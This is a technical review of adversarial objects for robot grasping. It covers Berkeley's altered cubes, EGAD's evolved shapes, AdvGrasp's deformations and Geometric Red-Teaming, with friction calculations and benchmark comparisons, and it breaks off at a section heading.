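Systematic perturbation never beat random perturbation. The GAN was three times as effective as either on the prisms but the weakest of the three on everything else. This may be because a prism has a few large flat faces, and tilting them enough to matter changes the shape more than the constraints allow, while the GAN can rearrange the whole object. But these figures aren't enough to tell which algorithm is best, because more deformation generally produces a larger reduction, and having to resemble one bottle is a different constraint from having to resemble bottles in general.

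The reductions are moderate. If a bottle starts with a graspability of 0.80, a 32% cut leaves 0.54, so a quarter of its sampled grasps would still achieve force closure more than half the time. *AdvGrasp*, a later paper by a different team (also Wang and colleagues), criticizes the deformations as often unrealistic and conspicuous.

### The altered cube

Ackerman describes a cube with shallow pyramids on three of its six sides, each opposite a flat side. One pyramid per pair of opposite sides is enough, because its sloping faces are not parallel to the flat side. The shallowest pyramid slopes at only 10 degrees.

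When the gripper closes square to the flat face, the force at that contact runs along the surface normal. At the other finger, the force is 10 degrees off the normal, so friction has to supply a sideways force of $\tan 10° \approx 0.18$ times the pressing force. If the coefficient of friction is below 0.18, that finger slides down the slope towards the edge of the cube. The two fingers then push along different lines, and the cube twists out of the grip. Squeezing harder doesn't help, because the sideways force needed grows in proportion to the pressing force.

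Turning the gripper 5 degrees splits the misalignment equally between the two contacts. The line between them is then 5 degrees off the normal at each contact, so the grasp needs a friction coefficient of only $\tan 5° \approx 0.09$. No line allows a lower coefficient, because its angles to the two normals must add up to at least 10 degrees.

The same calculation works for steeper pyramids. On a cube with 5 cm sides, a pyramid with slope $\theta$ has an apex height of $2.5\ \text{cm} \times \tan\theta$.

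| Slope | Apex height | Friction needed, closing square | Friction needed, best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4.4 mm | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 20° | 9.1 mm | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 30° | 14.4 mm | 0.58 | 0.27 |

Accounting for the altered shape helps a planner when the friction coefficient falls between the values in the last two columns. For a 10-degree pyramid, that range is 0.09 to 0.18. The cube is graspable in this range, but a planner that models it as an ordinary cube will close the gripper perpendicular to the flat face and drop it. Below 0.09 no planner can use that pair of faces, and above 0.18 even a planner using the wrong model succeeds.

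The 5 cm is only a convenient size. Graham's *What Robots Can't Grasp* cites Mahler as saying that the laboratory's printed objects measure around 10 cm and are meant to thwart 5 cm grippers. To fit whole between jaws that open 5 cm, the cube could have sides of at most about 4.6 cm, with an apex about 4 mm high. The friction needed depends only on the angle, so it is the same at every size.

The slope also weakens grasps that still hold. Tilting one side of the earlier two-dimensional block by 10 degrees, without moving the fingers, lowers the Ferrari-Canny quality from 1/3 to 0.21 at $\mu = 0.5$. At $\mu = 0.25$ it falls from 0.17 to 0.05, which leaves almost no margin. Turning the gripper by 5 degrees recovers about half of the loss at $\mu = 0.5$.

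A gripper that reaches straight down can reach only the two horizontal pairs when the cube rests on a flat face. In one of the three such positions, the 10-degree pyramid is on top, so the gripper has to use the steeper pyramids.

### The printed tests

In physical tests that Ackerman reports, a parallel-jaw gripper with point-contact fingers tried to pick up printed cubes and cuboctahedra. A Dex-Net policy had computed the grasps in simulation and predicted a 100% success rate, but the rate on the real objects was 13%. The article describes the tests as preliminary and does not give the number of trials. Even if there were only 15, with 2 successes, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 38%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

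The test's significance depends on which mesh the prediction was for. If the policy ran on a plain cube, the test shows only that a grasp planned for one object can fail on another. Ackerman says that the policy ran "on the object in simulation", in a sentence about attempts to pick up the adversarial objects. It therefore probably ran on the altered mesh, though the article doesn't say so outright.

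If that reading is right, the simulation included the pyramids and still predicted success. The friction model in Dex-Net 2.0 makes this plausible. Mahler and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. A grasp that closes squarely on a 10-degree slope needs a coefficient of about 0.18, and fewer than one draw in a thousand falls below that. Such a grasp therefore passes the force-closure check about 99.9% of the time, before accounting for pose errors. Even a 30-degree pyramid passes 99% of the time when grasped along the best line.

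An object designed to be less graspable can still have a grasp with a perfect predicted score, because the search lowers the 75th percentile of grasp quality, while the policy executes the best grasp it can find. The search may not have made that grasp any worse.

The evidence therefore suggests that the mechanical model overestimated how easily the altered object could be grasped, not that the network was fooled. It is still unclear which of the mechanical model's assumptions failed.

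Friction is the most likely cause of the failure. Ackerman gives no friction coefficient, but hard, pointed fingers usually grip much less well than the silicone tips on the Dex-Net 2.0 robot. Printing adds uncertainty, because research reviewed in *Wear and Dynamic Mechanical Analysis (DMA) of Samples* shows that the friction of printed plastic depends on layer thickness, pattern and fill density. The researchers also put on thimbles, pinched the objects between two fingers, and confirmed that they were hard to pick up. A person can see the pyramids and adjust, so the failure can happen without a mistaken belief about the shape. Robitzki, in *Engineers Build "Adversarial Objects" to Confuse Grabby Robots*, writes that most people can grab the objects easily, but cites no test. If so, the thimbles made the difference, because they are hard and slippery while fingertips are soft, although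 someone with bare hands can also use more than two fingers.

The friction coefficient would have to be below 0.09 for low friction alone to defeat the best grasp on the 10-degree pair. Small placement errors make the failures easier to explain. When Mahler and colleagues located known objects by matching camera data to stored models, the median error was 4.5 mm and 3.5 degrees. On the altered cube, a 3.5-degree rotation raises the friction needed from 0.09 to as much as 0.15 for the best grasp, and from 0.18 to 0.24 for a gripper that closes square to one face.

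A sideways shift can be worse than a rotation. The best line through the middle of the cube meets the pyramid about 2.5 mm from its apex, so an error of 4.5 mm can put the finger on the opposite slope. The line is then 15 degrees off the normal instead of 5, and the required coefficient of friction triples to 0.27. On a plain cube, the same shift doesn't change the required coefficient, and the same rotation requires only 0.06.

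Fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.2 would therefore hold a plain cube reliably but often drop the altered one. This fits a photo caption in Tech in Japan's *Special objects that are difficult to grab robots*, a translation of the *Spectrum* article, which says a gripper with point contacts picked up a regular cube but failed to pick up the altered one. The caption gives no counts, so it is an illustration rather than a proper control.

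The shape of the fingers probably matters too. A planner that aims for the middle of each face puts one finger on the apex, where a pointed fingertip can slide off in any direction. A wide, flat finger would rest against the apex and keep pushing straight towards the other finger, so the pyramids may be a much weaker attack on ordinary flat pads. The researchers told Ackerman they planned to try other grippers and suction. Repeating the test on the same prints with rubber tips on the same gripper would show how much of the failure comes from friction.

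### Whether a depth camera would see the pyramids

Ackerman also suggests that the pyramids are shallow enough for a 3D sensor to miss, so a robot would treat the object as an ordinary cube. This explanation cannot account for the 13% if the policy ran on the altered mesh, because the planner then had the exact shape. But it matters for a robot that plans from its own camera, as Dex-Net 2.0 does.

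A 4.4 mm rise is close to the limit of what common depth cameras can detect. *No-code robotic programming for agile production* quotes the Intel RealSense D415's specification, which allows an error of up to 2% within two metres, or 14 mm at a typical working distance of 70 cm. Mahler and colleagues trained their network with simulated noise that had a standard deviation of about 5 mm. *Single-Shot Structured Light Sensor for 3D Dense and Dynamic Reconstruction* describes a more accurate sensor, with an error of 0.55 mm on a flat surface at 40 cm. The error grows roughly in line with distance, which suggests about 1 mm at 70 cm, so this sensor should detect the apex easily.

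Noise in single pixels also overstates the difficulty. From 70 cm away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide captures the top of the cube in about 40 by 40 pixels. A planner that fits surfaces to all of these pixels can average out much of the random error, but not the systematic errors, which *Improving 3D Reconstruction Through RGB-D Sensor Noise Modeling* describes as one of the two main sources of noise in depth sensors.

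For a gripper coming from above, though, only the pyramids on the sides matter. An overhead camera sees a side pyramid almost edge-on, as a bulge in the cube's outline. For the 10-degree pyramid, the bulge is at most three or four pixels wide. If the camera blurs it into a straight edge, nothing in the image will lead the planner to turn the gripper, and the grasp will need twice as much friction as the best available grasp.

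## Evolved shapes that range from easy to hard to grasp

For Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues chose eight awkward shapes to print because they had features such as smooth curves and narrow openings. Each also had to fit the workspace, weigh less than 250 g and stand more than 1 cm tall. Papers on grasping often call these shapes "adversarial", although no attack produced them, and other laboratories adopted them as a test. In 2020, a group in Brisbane used an evolutionary algorithm to produce shapes at every level of difficulty.

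### Scores on the Dex-Net objects

The eight objects are only moderately hard. A robot executing random antipodal grasps succeeded in 58% of 80 attempts, ten per object. Dex-Net 2.0 succeeded 93% of the time after extra training on these same shapes, so that figure measures its performance on awkward but familiar shapes. A method that matched the camera data to stored models and looked up a precomputed grasp reached a similar 95%. On unfamiliar household objects, Dex-Net 2.0 succeeded 80% of the time and the matching method 52%.

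Even on these familiar shapes, the network's scores barely predicted which of its chosen grasps would work. Grasps scored above 0.5 succeeded 94% of the time, and the rest about 91%.

GG-CNN, the small per-pixel network that Morrison and colleagues built for closed-loop grasping, had never trained on the eight shapes. It succeeded in 67 of 80 attempts (84%) when it planned from a single image, and in 65 when it kept updating the grasp. The success criteria also differed, since Mahler's robot had to lift, carry and shake the object and Morrison's only had to lift it. The gap between 93% and 84% is about seven grasps, and chance alone would separate two equally good systems by that much roughly one time in ten.

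Kumra, Joshi and Sahin (2019), in *Antipodal Robotic Grasping using Generative Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, report 93 successes in 100 attempts with their network, GR-ConvNet. They list this beside GG-CNN's 84%, but they used ten printed objects instead of eight, a different robot, and colour images as well as depth. *PEGG-Net* (2022) reports a test closer to Dex-Net's, using 13 printed objects from the Dex-Net 2.0 collection that the network had not trained on. It succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts (93%), and in 117 when somebody moved the object during the attempt. The same network reached 96% on household objects, so these shapes are no longer much harder than ordinary ones for a good system.

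### How EGAD evolves its shapes

EGAD, the Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset, arranges shapes by two properties, how complex their geometry is and how hard they are for a two-finger gripper. Morrison and colleagues generated them as follows:

1. **Draw a shape.** A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that takes a position in space and outputs one number. The program evaluates it at every point of a 25 × 25 × 25 grid, fills in the points where the output passes a threshold, and wraps a mesh around them. It then smooths the mesh, keeps the largest piece and removes details too fine to print.
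2. **Mutate it.** A method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) adds or removes nodes and connections in the CPPN and changes its weights and activation functions. It can also combine parts of two parent networks.
3. **Score it.** The program computes the new mesh's complexity and grasp difficulty.
4. **File it.** An algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps an archive divided into 25 levels of complexity and 25 of difficulty, with room for four shapes in each cell. When a cell overflows, the algorithm discards the shape that most resembles others in the archive.
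5. **Repeat.** Each round draws 100 shapes from the archive and evolves 100 new ones. After 2,000 rounds the program has tried 200,000.

The CPPN also receives each point's distance from the centre and from the three axes, which makes many of the shapes symmetrical.

Complexity measures how varied the surface's curvature is. At each vertex $j$ of the mesh, the program adds up the angles $\phi_i$ of the triangles that meet there and subtracts the sum from a full turn:

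$$\Phi_j = 2\pi - \sum_i \phi_i.$$

The result is zero on a flat surface, $\pi/2$ at the corner of a cube, and negative where the surface bends like a saddle. The program sorts these values into 512 bins and computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the fraction of vertices in bin $b$. A cube whose mesh has only its eight corners as vertices scores zero, because all eight values are equal. A surface with bumps of many sizes scores high. The measure ignores where the bumps are, although their position matters a great deal to a gripper.

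The program measures difficulty by sampling 100 antipodal grasps and applying the 75th-percentile measure from the work on altered cubes and bottles. The scale runs from 0.004 for the easiest shapes to 0.0005 for the hardest. Dex-Net 2.0 required 0.002 for a good grasp.

To decide which shape to discard, the algorithm computes each shape's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the archive:

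$$\rho(m) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(m, m_i)\big).$$

The similarity score compares how the parts of two surfaces connect, so a rotated or rescaled copy doesn't count as new.

This search uses a shape's difficulty only to choose which cell the shape goes into, and within each cell it keeps the most unusual shapes. It differs from an attack, which rewards difficulty.

The finished archive holds 2,331 of a possible 2,500 shapes, or 93%. The gaps are mostly at the extremes, where a shape would have to be very simple but hard to grasp, or very complex but easy. Dex-Net 2.0's 1,497 models cover 37% of the same space, and 78 scanned objects from YCB, a standard set of household items, cover 3%. YCB's coverage is low mostly because the set is small, since 78 objects could fill at most 3.1% of the 2,500 places. Dex-Net's models could have filled 60%, but many of the complex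 ones are aircraft or chairs that closely resemble others in the set.

### Testing a robot on 49 of the shapes

Morrison and colleagues selected a seven-by-seven grid of 49 shapes for physical tests. Letters A to G mark increasing grasping difficulty and numbers 0 to 6 mark increasing complexity, so G6 is the hardest and most complex shape. The effect of size on graspability varies by shape, so every print has to be scaled to the gripper, with its smallest dimension at most 80% of the gripper's widest opening.

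GG-CNN controlled a Franka Panda arm with silicone fingertips and a 75 mm gripper opening. In each attempt, the robot took one depth image, executed the network's best grasp, and succeeded if it held the object 40 cm above the table. It made 20 attempts on each object, 980 in all, and succeeded in 58%. The success rate fell from 69% in row A to 40% in row G.

The success rate falls from A to G, as the mechanical measure predicts. But 31% of attempts failed even in the easiest row, and the shapes themselves can hardly explain those failures. The search never used GG-CNN's output, so the difficulty label is an independent prediction. The objects that depart from it are therefore the most informative about the rest of the system.

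Several simple shapes, including C1, D1 and E0, did much worse than expected because the fingers didn't go down far enough. GG-CNN sets the depth of a grasp relative to the surface at its centre, which is a poor guide on a rounded object, so the network chooses a bad grasp on a ball even though good ones exist. On a ball 60 mm across, the largest this gripper would be given, the fingers must touch at least 17 mm below the top if the friction coefficient is 0.5. If they touch any higher, the line between the contacts lies outside the friction cones and the ball is squeezed out downwards.

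E0 also exposed a bias that GG-CNN had learned from its training data. Most long objects in that data have grasps marked across their width, so the network grasped E0 across its sloping sides, although a lengthways grasp on its flat ends would have been stable.

C2 is harder to classify because its difficulty depends on which grasps the robot is allowed to use. It has few usable grasps from above, and GG-CNN can only grasp from above. The difficulty measure samples grasps from all directions, so it can rate an object as fairly easy even when a robot limited to grasps from above has almost no way to pick it up.

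Other shapes were easier to grasp than their labels suggested. E5 and D6 are covered in sharp protrusions, which would make a grasp with rigid fingers unstable. The silicone fingertips moulded around the spikes and held on, so the error here was in the mechanical measure. On F5 and G3, the robot succeeded by gripping a narrow part, which it could do because GG-CNN predicts how far to open the fingers.

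Morrison and colleagues diagnosed these causes by examining individual attempts. They did not repeat the test with deeper grasps or rigid fingertips, either of which would have checked the diagnosis directly.

### The same shapes with other planners

Prew, Breckon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models*, repeated the 980 attempts with a different network and a cheap arm whose gripper opens only 3 cm. They succeeded in 77% of attempts, and the success rate fell less from the easy rows to the hard ones than it had in the original test. Very few failures came from a wrong grasp depth, and most involved angled sides or raised edges. This fits the idea that many of GG-CNN's failures were avoidable, although the arm, the camera and the network had all changed.

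Simulation can keep the gripper fixed. *Learning Any-View 6DoF Robotic Grasping in Cluttered Scenes via Neural Surface Rendering* (2023) introduces NeuGraspNet, a detector that reconstructs hidden surfaces before it scores a grasp. The experiments compare it with other 6-DoF detectors trained on simulated household objects, first on piles of similar objects and then, without retraining, on piles of EGAD shapes. The table gives the share of attempted grasps that succeeded with the camera in a fixed position.

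| Detector | Household piles | EGAD piles |
|---|---|---|
| NeuGraspNet | 87% | 80% |
| EdgeGraspNet | 80% | 41% |
| GIGA | 83% | 27% |
| VGN | 77% | 14% |

The four detectors' success rates are within ten points of each other on household objects, but on EGAD shapes the best detector succeeds almost six times as often as the worst. Since the same simulated gripper can pick up these shapes 80% of the time, most of VGN's drop in success must be due to VGN itself. NeuGraspNet cleared 82% of the objects from the EGAD piles, compared with VGN's 12%, so it didn't get its score by attempting only easy objects. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a trial ended after two consecutive failures and the weaker detectors were tested on less of each pile.

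Allowing only grasps from above can also cause a bad result on EGAD. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* (2026) reports a simulated test on the 49 evaluation shapes. GG-CNN succeeded in 54% of attempts, close to its 58% on the real robot. On household models, it succeeded in 90%. A geometric method with no learning, which looks for opposing edges in the object's outline from above, reached 61%, and a network trained on its grasps reached 62%. When the geometric method worked from a point cloud and could approach from other directions, it reached 89%.

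The learned and unlearned top-down methods did almost equally well, so errors in what a network learned are not needed to explain most of these failures. The outline lacks depth information, and the best grasps may not be available from above. The 28-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra directions, because the point-cloud version executed its five highest-scoring grasps for each object, while the outline version executed five at random.

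EGAD's difficulty scale also applies only to two-finger grippers. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (Xu, Sun and Zou, 2026) trained a simulated hand with 12 powered finger joints. Its best policy, which had access to the object's full shape and to simulated touch, lifted 2,330 EGAD objects in 96% of attempts but 72 YCB objects in only 83%. This reversal may be partly because a hand that wraps around an object doesn't need two opposing faces, and partly because the two sets of objects differ in size or proportions.

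As with Dex-Net 2.0's 93%, readers of future EGAD scores will need to check whether the network trained on the test shapes. Researchers now use EGAD's shapes for training as well as testing, as *MISCGrasp* (2025) describes, and the 49 evaluation shapes don't measure how well a network grasps unfamiliar objects if it has trained on them.

### Evolving shapes against a network

EGAD can reveal a network's errors only by chance, because its search doesn't target them. The same loop could be adapted to target errors, since MAP-Elites needs only a score for each shape and no gradient.

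The network's regret is a better search target than its predicted grasp quality, because regret is large only when a good grasp exists and the network picks a worse one. A search for low predicted quality would turn up many shapes that really are hard to grasp, and the network would be right about those. Another option is to drop complexity as a grid axis and use the quality of the network's chosen grasp and the quality of the best available grasp as the two axes. Shapes with a good available grasp but a bad chosen one would then collect in one corner.

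The program already scores 100 grasps per shape, and the best of them gives a lower bound on $M(O)$, the quality of the best available grasp. Any regret computed from it is therefore an underestimate, at least under the mechanical model. Running GG-CNN would add little computing time. It takes 6 milliseconds per image, so one view of each of 200,000 shapes would take about 20 minutes, plus rendering time.

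As the spiky shapes show, the mechanical model could underrate a grasp that soft fingertips would hold. The search would then report an error that the real robot never makes, so the shapes it finds would still need printing and testing.

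## Everyday objects reshaped to defeat one chosen grasp

The Berkeley search for adversarial shapes tried to make an object hard to grasp from every side. AdvGrasp, a 2025 method from a different team, starts with one grasp that works and deforms the object until that grasp fails. Wang and colleagues argue that attacking every grasp at once is a harder optimisation problem, whereas an object altered to defeat a single grasp can still look like an ordinary soup can or banana.

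### Lift capability and stability

AdvGrasp scores a grasp in two ways. Lift capability is the weight that the grasp supports per unit of squeezing:

$$LC = \max_{F_\perp \in \mathcal{G}(w_g)} \frac{\|w_g\|}{\|F_\perp\|}.$$

Here $w_g$ is the wrench due to gravity, and $\mathcal{G}(w_g)$ contains every combination of normal forces that can balance it with the help of friction. The maximum selects the combination that needs the least squeezing. Stability, $GS$, is the Ferrari-Canny quality, which is the distance from the origin to the nearest face of the hull of contact wrenches.

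Tilting the surface under the fingers lowers stability, as the pyramids on the Berkeley cube did. Lift capability also falls if the centre of mass moves sideways from the line between the fingers, because the object then tries to swing around that line. Huang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips*, describe the limits of a soft fingertip as an ellipse: the more friction it uses to carry weight, the less it has left to resist twisting. Suppose a fingertip can resist a twist of at most $\gamma$ times its pressing force, as AdvGrasp assumes, and the centre of mass lies a horizontal distance $d$ from the line. Each of two fingers must then press with at least

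$$F = \frac{mg}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mu^2} + \frac{d^2}{\gamma^2}}.$$

For a 1 kg object with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 3$ mm, this is 8.2 N when the centre of mass is on the line, 18 N when it is 1 cm away, and 34 N at 2 cm. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3 without giving a unit. $\gamma$ has to be a length, and if they meant metres, twisting would hardly matter in their simulations.

The attack minimises both scores together with a smoothness penalty:

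$$O' = \arg\min_O\ LC + \lambda_1\, GS + \lambda_2 \sum_{v}\Big\|\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{v'\in N(v)}(v'-v)\Big\|^2,$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of vertices next to $v$, $\lambda_1 = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda_2 = 50$. The penalty compares each vertex with the average of its neighbours, so spikes are expensive. A broad, gentle bulge costs little, however large it is, because no term measures the distance from the original shape. Wang and colleagues measured that distance afterwards and describe the changes as minimal.

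### Bending the object from a surrounding box

AdvGrasp reshapes an object by enclosing it in a box and moving a grid of control points on the box's faces, rather than moving vertices one at a time. Each vertex follows a weighted average of these points, so moving one control point bends the nearby surface smoothly.

The search uses simulated annealing. Each step nudges the control points at random and keeps the change if the objective falls. To escape poor solutions, the search sometimes keeps a change that raises the objective, but it does so less often as a "temperature" drops. The temperature falls 2% at a time from 1,000 to 0.00001, which takes about 900 reductions. The program then halves the grid spacing and starts again, for five rounds in all. If the lengths are in metres, the spacing shrinks from 4 cm to 2.5 mm and the nudges from 2 mm to about 0.1 mm. Early rounds can therefore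 change the object's proportions, and later ones can adjust the patch of surface under a fingertip.

### Results on 20 simulated objects

The benchmark, AdvGrasp-20, takes 20 objects from the GraspNet-1Billion dataset. For each object, Dex-Net 2.0 and the dataset's own network proposed five two-finger grasps each, and a third program proposed five three-finger grasps. Wang and colleagues kept only the grasps that lifted the original object in PyBullet, a physics simulator. They counted a grasp as failed if the object shifted by more than 2 cm or turned by more than 10 degrees, and used three measures:

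- **Least force:** the gripper holds a 1 kg object at 50 N and loosens by 0.2 N at a time until the object slips.
- **Greatest mass:** each finger can press with up to 50 N, and the object's mass rises from 1 kg in steps of 0.1 kg.
- **Greatest disturbance:** the gripper holds 1 kg with up to 50 N per finger while the simulator applies 8-millisecond pushes from 50 directions, increasing them by 1 N at a time.

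The table gives averages over the 20 objects, calculated from the published results for each one.

| Measure | Original | Attack on lift | Attack on stability | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fingers: least force | 19.8 N | 27.3 N | 25.6 N | 26.1 N |
| Two fingers: greatest mass | 3.6 kg | 3.2 kg | 3.3 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Two fingers: greatest disturbance | 32.8 N | 24.9 N | 22.0 N | 21.6 N |
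| Three fingers: least force | 11.8 N | 19.2 N | 15.3 N | 19.9 N |
| Three fingers: greatest mass | 5.8 kg | 3.5 kg | 3.2 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Three fingers: greatest disturbance | 43.0 N | 30.8 N | 32.7 N | 27.4 N |

The attacks clearly weaken grasps on average, even with a third finger. For every object, the combined attack reduced the maximum mass that three fingers could lift.

Under the combined attack, the least two-finger force rises for 14 objects and falls for six. It rises from 8.3 to 33.2 N for the strawberry but falls from 29.2 to 14.6 N for the toy airplane, which by this measure became much easier to hold. The attack on lift alone also made the airplane easier to hold, lowering the force to 11.9 N and raising the greatest mass from 3.6 to 4.6 kg. One possible reason is that the search scores a grasp by its contact points, but the simulated fingers may touch the altered surface somewhere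 else when they close.

The strawberry's original grasp could hardly have improved, since two fingers squeezing horizontally on vertical surfaces need at least 8.2 N to hold 1 kg at this friction. Across the benchmark, too, the attack mainly worsened grasps that were originally good. The average required force rises from 13.5 to 26.3 N for the ten objects that originally needed the least, but barely changes for the other ten, from 26.2 to 26.0 N.

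A random dent might disrupt a grasp chosen for the original shape about as much as an optimised one does. Comparing the attacks with random deformations of equal size would settle this, just as random patches serve as controls in tests of printed patterns. Wang and colleagues compare their three attacks only with the original objects, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the optimisation.

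Two of the measures also give conflicting results. Under Coulomb friction, all the forces in a static grasp scale with the object's weight, so a grasp that holds 1 kg with 14.6 N should hold about 3.4 kg with 50 N. The altered airplane's simulated limit was 1.8 kg, half that of the original, even though the altered airplane needed less force to hold. The least force needed to hold the strawberry quadrupled, yet its greatest mass only fell from 4.3 to 4.1 kg. Small slips that add up as the test changes the load, or the way the simulator models contact, might explain some of this.

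Contact is hard to simulate. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021) compared simulated predictions with 2,000 real grasps on 16 adversarial objects. A simulator that models how soft fingertips bend reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85 out of 1. Isaac Gym, another physics simulator, scored 0.09 lower, and simpler mechanical models scored 0.03 to 0.20 lower.

### Two objects on a real gripper

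For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues printed a soup can and a container of Dabao SOD skin lotion, each in its original and altered shapes. They hollowed out the prints, split them in half and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. With a grip of up to 30 N, a two-finger gripper lifted the original lotion container but dropped the altered one. At 20 N, it lifted the original can and dropped the altered one.

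Both forces lie between the simulated minimums needed to hold the original and altered shapes (27.9 and 32.8 N for the lotion, 16.2 and 32.0 N for the can). The simulator therefore predicted all four outcomes correctly, which is encouraging, especially for the lotion, where the minimums differ by only about 5 N. But by the same figures, a 35 N grip would have held all four prints.

Two objects are too few to show much about how often the attack works. Wang and colleagues report one outcome per print, and two drops in two attempts are consistent with any true drop rate above about 16%. They also tested only objects that had become harder to hold in simulation. Printing the airplane would have been more informative because the simulator's measures gave conflicting results for it.

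The position of the lead balls is a further complication, because by the formula above a 1 cm shift in the centre of mass can double the force needed. Hanging the prints from a string would show whether their centres of mass differ. *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation* (2025) uses this method on everyday objects.

### Grasps that PointNetGPD still rated as good

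Some earlier attacks, such as the one by Alharthi and Brandão, lower a grasp-quality network's score. Wang and colleagues object that a lower score does not necessarily make the grasp fail. To show how much scores and outcomes can differ, they had the network PointNetGPD classify the benchmark's grasps before and after the attack. Most grasps on the altered objects failed in simulation, but PointNetGPD still rated many of them as good.

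In *PointNetGPD*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2018) cropped the point cloud to the region between the fingers and gave the network only those points. To label each training grasp, they raised the friction coefficient from 0.4 until the grasp became antipodal, scored the grasp by the inverse of that coefficient, and added a small term from a frictionless wrench analysis. A "good" grasp is roughly one that needs a coefficient below 0.6. On test grasps, the network matched these labels 85% of the time from a single view and 92% with a full point cloud.

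The network gets no information about the object's weight, its centre of mass or the grip strength. Even if it correctly predicts that the contacts line up well, the object can slip because the gripper squeezes too gently. Recalculating the friction needed at the altered contacts would show whether the network was wrong about them. If the required friction is still below 0.6, the prediction about the contacts was correct, but the training label was too narrow to predict the outcome. If it is higher, the network was wrong about the shape.

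The comparison also has problems. Liang and colleagues designed PointNetGPD for parallel-jaw grippers, but the benchmark includes three-finger grasps. The metric that Wang and colleagues call physical is another PyBullet simulation, and its result depends on how hard the gripper squeezes.

More importantly, the experiment tests the reverse of their objection. They argue that an attacker can fool the network while the grasp still holds, but they show that a grasp can fail while the network still rates it highly. Both can happen when scores predict outcomes poorly. A direct test would use an attack to lower a network's score for a grasp, then execute that grasp anyway.

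### If the robot plans a new grasp

AdvGrasp assumes the robot repeats the old grasp on the altered object. This is realistic when a robot looks up stored grasps for known parts, as the matching method in the Dex-Net 2.0 tests did. Someone could swap in a slightly altered part, and the robot would grasp it as before. But most systems in this literature take a new image and plan a new grasp.

The attack lowers $q(g, O')$ for one grasp $g$, but $M(O')$, the quality of the best grasp still available, may hardly change. The benchmark has up to ten two-finger grasps per object, so an object deformed to defeat one could be tried with the others with little extra work. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

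Other work suggests that choosing a new grasp can help a great deal when the problem is twisting. Huang and colleagues had a gripper limited to 15 N pick up a hammer at random points along its length, and two of ten attempts succeeded. When they restricted the grasps to within 15 mm of the centre of mass, all ten attempts succeeded.

A camera cannot locate the centre of mass of an object with uneven density, such as a 3D print filled with lead, but a robot can estimate it by lifting the object. In *Learning to Double Guess* (2025), a robot picks up an object, estimates its centre of mass from force and torque readings, then turns it to the angle that should be most informative and measures again. In *Center-of-Mass-based Robust Grasp Planning for Unknown Objects Using Tactile-Visual Sensors* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the robot tries again closer to the estimated centre of mass when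 the object slips. This raised the success rate by 31% over a planner that relied on vision.

The robot could also keep the old grasp and squeeze harder. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, built a gripper with touch sensors that re-estimates an object's mass, stiffness and friction as it lifts, and adjusts its force 250 times a second. They wanted to avoid bruising fruit, but with the same feedback, a gripper could hold the altered soup can at 32 N instead of 20. This wouldn't work for something fragile, like the tofu in Huang and colleagues' tests, which could take only 3.2 N.

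Looking at the object again helps only if the planner then picks a better grasp. A planner that relies on PointNetGPD's scores could rate the spoiled grasp as highly as before and choose it again. An attacker can also optimise the shape against the planner itself. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Contact-GraspNet, which plans new grasps for each object. On printed objects, its success rate fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials on each altered shape.

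## Shapes found by running the robot's policy in simulation

AdvGrasp spoils one grasp but doesn't test whether the robot would have chosen a different one. Goel and colleagues' method, Geometric Red-Teaming, lets the robot choose. It deforms an object, has a simulated robot attempt the task with it many times, and searches for the deformation that makes the robot fail most often. "Red-teaming" is a security term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Goel and colleagues call the resulting objects CrashShapes.

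The search solves

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\ J(\pi, D_\theta(M)),$$

where $M$ is the original mesh, $D_\theta$ a deformation with parameters $\theta$, $\pi$ the policy and $J$ its success rate over many rollouts. The search needs only $J$, so this is a black-box attack, and the same loop can test a grasp detector, a controller that plugs in a connector and one that opens drawers.

### The search loop

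1. The program marks 25 points spread over the object's surface. Some of them become handles, which the search will move, while anchor points stay fixed. A person can pick the handles, or a vision-language model (GPT-4o) can do it from four pictures of the object with the points numbered. The model proposes groups of handles and then ranks them, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and second by how useful the change would be for attacking a grasping policy. For a bowl, it suggested widening or narrowing the rim, altering the side profile, or changing the depth.
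2. The program deforms the mesh. Each triangle has a 3 × 3 matrix, its Jacobian, which describes how the triangle stretches and turns. The program finds the vertex positions that best agree with all these matrices while the anchors stay put, and adjusts the matrices until the handles reach their new positions. Neighbouring triangles share vertices, so the change spreads smoothly over the surface.
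3. The policy attempts the task with the new shape in Isaac Gym. For grasping, 64 copies of the robot each try once, with the object in a different starting position.
4. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to refill the batch.
5. It adds random noise to half of the handles in each copy, chosen at random. The other handles stay where they were, so the search can refine one part of the object without undoing a useful change elsewhere.

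Each search covers 100 shapes in ten rounds of ten and takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card. A user can also cap the average distance the handles move. If a candidate exceeds the cap, the program shrinks all its handle movements by the same factor.

The deformation method comes from a mesh-editing system whose second stage uses an image-generating model to make the result look more realistic. Goel and colleagues left that stage out. The stage raised the time per shape from 22 seconds to 10 minutes and badly distorted the head of a USB plug, which the anchors were supposed to protect.

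### Contact-GraspNet on 22 household objects

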